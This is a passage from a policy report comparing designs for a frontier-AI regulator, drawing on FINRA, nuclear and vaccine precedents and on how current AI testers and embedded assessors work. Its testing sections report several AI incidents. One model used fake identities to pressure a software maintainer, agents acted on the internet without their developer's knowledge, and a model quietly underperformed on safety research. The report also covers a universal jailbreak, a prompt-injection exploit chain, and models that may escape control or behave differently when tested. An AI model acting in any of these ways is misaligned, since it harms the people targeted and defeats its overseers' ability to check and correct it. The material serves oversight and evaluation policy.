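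The sale shows that a regulator of this kind can work without owning the business it built. The NASD kept policing trading on Nasdaq under contract, so it could still see what happened there. An AI regulator could likewise keep auditing its old laboratory after selling it. The sale does not show that the 1996 separation had failed, because the NASD gave it only four years. Nasdaq also wanted to leave so that it could become a licensed exchange and sell shares to the public. But the sale was gradual, so for six years the NASD held a shrinking stake in a market it helped to police. An AI treaty might need to set a much shorter deadline.

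Complaints about leniency continued after the sale. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting brokerage firms before investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms counted at least 13 that deserved it. These critics have their own interests, and Kahn does not compare FINRA with a government regulator. Still, divestment could not cure leniency that came from the industry's money and influence.

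### Four plans in eleven weeks

Between 14 July and 29 September 2026, four plans for overseeing frontier AI in the United States became public. Three were modeled on FINRA, and under the fourth, developers would police themselves.

| | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who pays | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body (July) | The new body, at first in consultation with leading developers | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the industry | Three developers are planning a version without government oversight |
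| White House plan (July) | A regulator under the SEC, with advice from AI and financial companies | Undecided | Undecided | A draft executive order stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside auditors, and perhaps the body itself | Not announced, but presumably the developers | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Joint Commitment (September) | Each company, within broad common requirements | The company and independent auditors | Presumably each company | Six companies have signed, with no means of enforcement |

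Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the first proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A model would count as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on the proposed body's benchmarks. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted a board with an independent majority.

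His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the leading developers wanted different things. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block releases from its first day. Altman preferred an American-led international forum resembling the IAEA.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers wanted predictable rules because the government had been improvising. In June it had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models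 temporarily, and it had asked OpenAI to change another model before release. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate its powers to a self-regulatory body.

The government has since moved away from this idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a draft executive order for a federally supervised body failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies then went ahead on their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information reported the body's provisional name and that it would have no government oversight.

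The Standards Authority would set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored its rules. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), adds that the Authority would turn the developers' voluntary promises into specific standards. The companies had not decided whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the Commerce Department now does. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming its chief executive.

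On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give their oversight staff enough authority, and to submit to independent audits. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on these controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced means of enforcing it. Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions open.

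The Joint Commitment creates no common body, so it resembles FINRA least. Its audits could still become useful if the Standards Authority, or somebody more independent, wrote the auditors' standards. Without such standards, one company could pass its audit with the same practices that made another company fail.

### What developers can contribute

The SEC defended self-regulation even in its report on the NASD's failures. It argued that people in an industry know it in detail, can respond quickly to new problems, save the government money, and can hold one another to higher standards than the law requires. But it added that a self-regulator must find out what is happening in its market and act on what it finds.

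The argument from expertise is stronger for AI than for share trading. The SEC could work out what Nasdaq's dealers were doing from prices and telephone recordings, whereas few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. Developers also have the computing power needed for large-scale tests, and Hassabis expects that hiring good researchers will require industry money. An industry body might also start work sooner than a regulator that had to wait for Congress.

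But none of this requires developers to control the body. They could lend staff, explain their methods and pay a compulsory fee while other people decide what counts as safe. The market makers in the NASD knew more about Nasdaq than anybody else, and they used their position on the NASD's committees to protect a custom that made them money.

### Incumbents and funders

Established companies can shape rules in ways that keep others out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, so a complicated certification process would burden them relatively little. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies and universities but not a newcomer whose first frontier model had to pass tests that its largest competitors had helped write.

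Smaller developers had already experienced some of this in August, when the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release and previewed it only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, because smaller and open-source developers had generally not seen it.

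A joint pause coordinated by a standards body might be what safety requires, but it would also be an agreement among competitors about when to release their products. Nasdaq's dealers called their custom professional and ethical, and some of them seem to have believed it. A public authority should therefore have to approve any agreed slowdown and be able to see the evidence for it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry about industry funding in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in July. Nguyen had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. The three compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules give public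 governors more seats than industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now runs a safety organisation, objected to voluntary participation. He told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a clear timetable for making the rules compulsory. Hassabis says the tests must first prove effective, but he gives no date and does not say who would decide whether they had.

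### Dividing the work and the money

Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three functions from the start, each with its own institution and source of money. The first, writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", should receive no money from AI companies. The second is building shared testing tools so that different evaluators get comparable results. AI companies could fund this work through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The third is running the evaluations, which would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining a defence research organisation such as RAND with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

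This division is sensible because a company gains much less influence by paying for testing equipment than by paying for the definition of a pass. But the paper does not say where the neutral money would come from. It also concedes that nobody has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, so the proposed evaluators would have to learn by doing.

They also recommend that companies commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Because models keep changing, the body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, not just one version on one day. Rules on later employment would keep evaluators from treating the job as a step towards a better-paid one at a frontier company.

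*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) offers accounting as a better precedent than FINRA. Professional accounting bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it much like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their links with firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over appointments to the board but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

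Gadinis prefers this design partly because, after a Supreme Court decision in June, an American president can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency. But accounting took nearly 30 years to arrive at this design, and did so because the SEC had something the profession wanted. The NASD also reformed itself while the SEC was investigating it. As reported in September, the Standards Authority would have no such overseer, so it would lack the part of the FINRA model that corrected the NASD.

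### Several rivals and one former monopolist

A standards body shared by competitors would have different weaknesses from a successor regulator. Bias towards one member's design would be hard to hide, because Google would notice if a safety test favoured OpenAI's methods, and vice versa. The greater danger is rules that suit all the members, such as mild penalties, high costs for newcomers, or tests written around the kind of model they all build.

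A former monopolist would have no competitor inside the organisation to object when it favoured its own design. If it kept a full laboratory, it would have a reason to be too strict with everyone else. But licensees would not elect its board, and it could demand access to their models as a condition of the licence, whereas an industry body has to negotiate for access. Other countries would also have more reason to trust a treaty organisation. Nguyen and colleagues expect American allies to be reluctant to accept a body financed by American companies as the judge of international standards.

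Divestment could expose the successor regulator to problems like FINRA's if governments then asked licensees to fund it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one might cost the regulator a large part of its budget. The member states could reduce this dependence by paying for standards and licensing, and charging developers only for shared testing equipment, at rates fixed in advance by the treaty.

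## Testing frontier models without building them

Several government institutes and nonprofit groups already test frontier models without training any of their own. They are the closest existing thing to a safety laboratory, so their record can be used to check the 1946 argument that inspectors who do not build soon fall behind. The comparison is imperfect, because most of these testers need a company's permission, whereas a successor regulator could demand access by law. It would also start with people who had just been training frontier models, though their knowledge would soon start to go out of date.

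### The British institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. According to DSIT's 2025–26 annual report, the Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. In an August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the Institute describes itself as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. Its annual budget is still less than a fifth of the $0.5 billion that Abecassis and colleagues give as the cost of the largest training run of 2025. Developers have agreed to let the Institute see models before release, but it has no legal power to require this.

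In April 2026 the Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network to attack. A complete attack took 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling it, and the Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed, and got through 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders to notice and respond, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

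That month the Institute also looked for a *universal jailbreak* in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden request. Its experts took six hours to find one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI, which had missed it, changed the safeguards, but the version it then provided had a configuration fault, so the Institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. The Institute had the skill to find the weakness but not the power to delay the release until it had a working copy of the repaired system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* used the model's release to criticise government testing in general.

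It also needs a lot of computing power. In July the Institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at a type of cyberattack. A tester with only enough computing power for ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one with enough for 200 has a 98 per cent chance. The tester with less computing power would probably report that the model could not carry out the attack.

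Testing can itself be dangerous. The Institute's first report on trends in frontier AI found early signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model, according to Greenberg, writing for the news site DIGIT. Later models were harder to contain. During one of the Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions among its related news, and the Institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

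Anthropic temporarily stopped outside testers from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models after incidents in such evaluations, which it reported in July. It has since let them resume under stricter rules, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The pause may have been sensible, but the developer chose it, and a regulator would want to make that decision itself. To justify confidence in its decision, the regulator would need good enough secure facilities.

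### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is much smaller and gets about $10 million a year from Congress. It too depends on voluntary agreements to see unreleased models.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. At first the flaws seemed useless because other protections blocked them. CAISI's engineers then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. About half the time, the combination let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

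CAISI could study the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models without anyone's permission because DeepSeek lets anyone download their weights. Its study, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When researchers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

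The figures are striking, but the Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, and its secretary presented the figures as proof of American superiority. So a regulator can favour one side's products even if it built none of them.

Outside testing can also correct a developer's claims about its own model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the frontier, as Transformer noted. CAISI tested the model and estimated the gap at about eight months.

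In June 2026 an executive order gave national security agencies a larger role in testing. They must design a classified test of cyber capabilities, and developers may then choose to show the government the most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from the developers.

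### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model itself, through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. It has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience with them.

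The Office trains no frontier models. It had a little over 125 employees in 2025, many of whom worked on innovation and industrial policy rather than testing. Much of its expertise therefore comes from outside. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel of up to 60 experts can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

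Members of the panel must be independent of AI developers. This protects their judgement but excludes most people who have recently trained a frontier model. NASA described the same dilemma with spacecraft reviewers. The Office may therefore have too few people who know what to ask for, even with a right to see almost everything.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements with *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access somewhat like that of its staff. Before that, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, though OpenAI points out that it had given some of them earlier versions since GPT-4. In early 2026 four companies let the nonprofit evaluator METR test models that only their own staff were using. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,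 the companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI, and approved what METR could publish from it.

Apollo Research specialises in finding deceptive behaviour in models. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why late testing is not enough. Long before its public release, a model might escape its developer's control or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo cites the summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have caught it.

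Anthropic went furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, describes a plan to close the gap between what evaluators and the developer understand about the developer's systems. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessors use, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms and mentions Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

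Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with four organisations, but the programme offers less access than he promised.

| Assessor | What it may see | Limits on its reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, and conversations with staff | No veto. Anthropic can redact narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction justified |
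| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, including unreleased ones and earlier versions, with training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models with their written-out reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
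| METR at OpenAI | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings |

Most of the details come from the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly what it could not examine as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused. An unredacted copy of its findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

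Conversations with staff are the most restricted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These rules would make it hard for an employee to warn an assessor quietly.

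In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that such work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

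*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a company's safety tests are inadequate, because the model may be released before the finding is published.

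### Permission and legal right

The company being assessed chooses all these assessors, negotiates the scope of their work, and can decline to renew the agreement. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself admits it could lose future access because it is willing to criticise redactions. METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments apart from computing and similar help, but wanting to be invited back can also influence what an evaluator writes.

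A regulator with a right of access could choose what to examine, demand the same access from every developer, and penalise one that refused. It could also act on evidence it was not allowed to publish. An embedded assessor usually has to persuade the company or the public, so a redaction can remove much of its influence. Secrecy would affect a regulator's decision less, but would still make it hard for outsiders to check.

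However, legal powers do not guarantee better access. METR's staff can ask an Anthropic engineer a question over lunch, while a regulator that relied on formal requests might wait weeks for carefully drafted answers. The best arrangement would probably be for the regulator to place its own staff inside each licensee, as bank supervisors do, and keep its legal powers in reserve.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

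The first large assessment shows how much a small team can learn this way. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that largely build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check them. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied private data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

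METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was 1.4 times the earlier one. It could not tell whether the difference arose because Anthropic's past scores had been too low or because other companies had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

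METR also disagreed with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had never trained a frontier model, but once it had the data, it could challenge a developer's judgement about the developer's own models.

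Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything from this assessment that was not public. That is much broader than the narrow categories it described in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

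Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was to verify how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It had the staff to do this but no authority to make Anthropic continue.

METR had more success at OpenAI in the summer. In a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, another safety group, it found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

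### What builders still know better

Developers have most of the relevant people and data. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) warns that a few firms control so much of the computing power, money, expertise and access that governments may come to depend on those firms for the evidence needed to regulate them. Komaitis wants many countries to build up testing institutes that check one another's work, and doubts that every country needs a frontier laboratory.

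A developer's staff also use its models all day, often months before anyone else sees them, so they are likely to notice odd behaviour first. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its staff had noticed one of its models doing poor work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. An outside tester with a fixed list of experiments might never have given the model such tasks.

But the staff could notice this because they were using the model for research, not because they had trained it. A safety laboratory that used licensees' models in its daily work would have a similar chance of spotting such faults, if it got the models early enough.

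Companies that build models also miss a great deal of what those models do, particularly when thousands of copies are running. Сизов writes that cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August, and links to TechCrunch reports of two cases in which OpenAI's agents acted on the open internet without the company's knowledge.

### Where the gap comes from

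Most of the failures described here had causes that a regulator could remove without training a frontier model. The British institute could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards because it had a faulty copy. METR could not finish its check on computing power because Anthropic withdrew it. Transluce cannot publish what it learns about internal models because its contract forbids it. Money would fix the shortage of tests. In each case the testers knew what they wanted to examine.

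Pay is a harder problem to solve. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for a government job but far below what frontier developers offer. In its report on Anthropic, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Other auditors may accept such offers, and a regulator that lost its best auditors this way would also have reason to question how rigorously they had examined their future employer.

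Nonprofit evaluators can raise large sums, at least for now. METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also reported two security incidents, including the theft of a key to public models, but believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Outside bodies will have to spend more on security as they see more of the developers' secrets.

Some of the gap probably does come from not building models. Apollo's questions at OpenAI include whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developer's control. An auditor can answer much of this from records and earlier versions of the model. But somebody has to train another model to find out whether a different training method would have avoided the problem, and an auditor who has never done this may accept too easily that the alternative was impractical. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees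 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, makes the broader point that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The British institute points out that many of its technical staff came from leading companies, so its results show what former builders can do, but not what people without frontier laboratory experience could do. No study separates the two groups. Good testing may therefore depend on a steady supply of recent builders, even if the testing body itself builds nothing. A regulator could recruit them for a few years at a time, and would need rules about what they could examine on arrival and where they could work afterwards.

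Building frontier models may help a regulator less than expected on the hardest questions. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers, who had trained the models, were also very uncertain about it. They could not say with confidence how much AI was speeding up their work.

A safety laboratory could do many training experiments on smaller models. Where a result might change with scale, the regulator could make the licensee run the experiment on a frontier model and let the regulator's staff watch. These experiments would take up the licensee's time and computing power, and the two sides would argue over how many were reasonable. This would still cost much less than maintaining a second frontier laboratory to check the first.

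## How the cases bear on each option

No institution has been in exactly the position of a successor regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission comes closest, and the others share only some features with the AI case.

| Body | What it built or ran | Rivals among its licensees? | How it separated the functions | What went wrong | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (planned in 1946) | Mines, enrichment plants, reactors | None in dangerous work | Combined them on purpose | Governments never created it | Nothing, though the IAEA later inspected without building reactors |
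| Atomic Energy Commission | Weapons, test reactors, a breeder programme | No, it needed its licensees to succeed | Within one agency, then by division into two | Lenient licensing, too little research on reactors in use | The new regulator got the research managers but few laboratories |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety experiments | No | Separate agency | Overlooked small faults, later lost researchers and test facilities | A research office |
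| ASNR (France) | Safety research and expert opinions | No | One president over experts and decisions since 2025 | Too early to say, though critics fear for the experts' independence | Its own laboratories |
| Naval Reactors | All the US Navy's reactors | No licensees | Hardly at all, apart from outside advice | No reactor accident by its own account, but little variety of design | Everything |
| Division of Biologics Standards | A rubella vaccine strain | Yes | Not at all | A better strain came late, and weak vaccines went on sale | Researchers who also review applications |
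| Federal Reserve | Payment services | Yes | Barriers between staff, and pricing rules | Slow to end a legal advantage, and gives a new service away almost free | All the main services |
| NASD | The Nasdaq market | No, but the firms it regulated ran its board | Subsidiaries, then a sale | Ignored a custom that cost investors money | Surveillance of Nasdaq under contract |
| AI testing institutes and nonprofits | Tests | No | Never trained frontier models | Too little access and computing power | Does not apply |

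### Rivals, speed and variety

Only the vaccine division and the Federal Reserve regulated organisations that competed with their own product. The Federal Reserve has the cleaner record, partly because payments are easy to compare. Anyone can check whether a transfer arrived and look up its price. The vaccine division had to weigh one uncertain danger against another, and its scientists had built their careers on one of the two methods. Judging a frontier model is much more like the vaccine division's task. The Federal Reserve's methods might make a full laboratory sell its models fairly, but they would do little to make it judge other developers' models fairly.

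When a regulator that also built the technology had no rivals, its bias depended on what it wanted from others. The Atomic Energy Commission was lenient because it wanted utilities to build reactors, while the Navy's reactor office is strict because it wants foreign ports to admit its ships. A successor regulator that sold its own models would have reason to be lenient with them and strict with everyone else's. Divestment would remove both motives, but a regulator that was then funded by its licensees' fees would have a new reason to be lenient.

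Frontier models change much faster than reactors, so the nuclear cases are weaker evidence for a safety laboratory than they first appear. But that speed is also a reason against keeping a full laboratory and planning to correct its faults later. Seventeen years passed between Congress's first serious look at dividing the Atomic Energy Commission and the law that did it. The Federal Reserve took twelve years to let private banks collect cheques on nearly equal terms, and the better rubella strain took most of a decade to reach Americans. An AI regulator could do a lot of damage in a tenth of that time, so its founders would have to write the safeguards into the treaty.

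The variety of designs matters because people who build a system learn most about systems like it. Naval Reactors knows its reactors so well partly because nearly all of them are of one type. The leading AI developers also build broadly similar models at present, so a regulator that trained such a model would learn a good deal about its licensees' work. If the consortium had followed MAGIC's plan and used its monopoly to develop safer architectures, its laboratory would know much less about the models it had to license. The argument from expertise is therefore strongest if the consortium built the kind of model other developers want to build, but it would then also compete most directly with its licensees.

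### How much bias is too much

An invented example shows how a laboratory's knowledge and its bias might trade off. Suppose a regulator gives each model a risk score out of 100. Its tests are noisy, so repeated tests of the same model give different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this noise. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from test to test, such as three points added to every model unlike the regulator's own. A common measure of overall accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the score and the truth:

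mean squared error = (standard error)² + (bias)²

In this example, the regulator has a standard error of 4 points without a laboratory and 2 with a full one. We assume for now that it is biased only when it has the laboratory. Its mean squared error on a single test is then 16 without the laboratory, and 4 plus the square of its bias with it. The laboratory therefore makes the regulator more accurate only if the bias is below √12, or about 3.5 points.

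If each regulator averages ten independent tests, the squared noise falls to a tenth, from 16 to 1.6 and from 4 to 0.4, but the bias stays the same. The full laboratory is now better only if its bias is below √1.2, or about 1.1 points.

| Bias of the full laboratory | Its error on one test (16 without a laboratory) | Its error over ten tests (1.6 without a laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
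| 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 16.4 |

The more tests a regulator can afford, the less it gains from a laboratory that makes each test more precise, and the more it loses from bias. This favours spending on tests over training models.

However, a regulator without a laboratory may be biased too, because it gets more of its evidence from licensees, who want to look safe. If that evidence shifts its scores by 2 points, its error over ten tests is 5.6, and a regulator with a full laboratory has a smaller error as long as its own bias is no more than about 2.3 points. With a very large number of tests, the less biased regulator has the smaller error. The case against a full laboratory therefore depends on giving the regulator some other source of independent evidence.

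A safety laboratory might reduce the standard error without adding bias. If it brought the error down to 2.5, a full laboratory would be more accurate on a single test only if its own bias were below 1.5, and over ten tests only if its bias were below about 0.5. Whether 2.5 is realistic depends on how much testing skill comes from training frontier models. The experience of today's AI testers suggests that access and computing power matter more, though many of their staff once worked for developers. A safety laboratory would also have some bias if its scientists invented their own training methods, as the vaccine division's scientists invented their own strain.

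The example leaves out dangers that nobody thinks to test for, which no standard error can capture. People who train models may discover such a danger in their daily work, but people with a different background may think of one that builders have learned to ignore. The formula also treats a score that is too high as being as bad as one that is too low, although releasing a dangerous model could be far worse than delaying a safe one. Ten tests of one model usually share some method or assumption, so some of their error will not average out. The scores also don't measure the harm done when developers drop promising designs or disclose less because they distrust the regulator.

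### The cost of the frontier

A frontier laboratory costs far more to run than the final training runs of its models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive single run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. But before the final run, a developer also pays for many experiments, practice runs and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. A treaty that budgeted only for final runs would therefore cover a small part of the laboratory's costs.

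Spending has since grown fast. Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending and progress. That figure does not separate research and development from serving customers. OpenAI's commitments for 2026 total about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising about 3.5-fold a year.

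Companies can pay such bills because they have customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion against operating expenses of $17.5 billion. A regulator with a full laboratory could avoid the expense of serving customers by selling nothing, but governments would then have to provide several billion dollars every quarter, with no obvious limit. They would be under constant pressure to let the laboratory earn revenue. Governments could in principle fund a full laboratory that never competes with its licensees, but they probably would not do so for long.

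### The cost of trailing it

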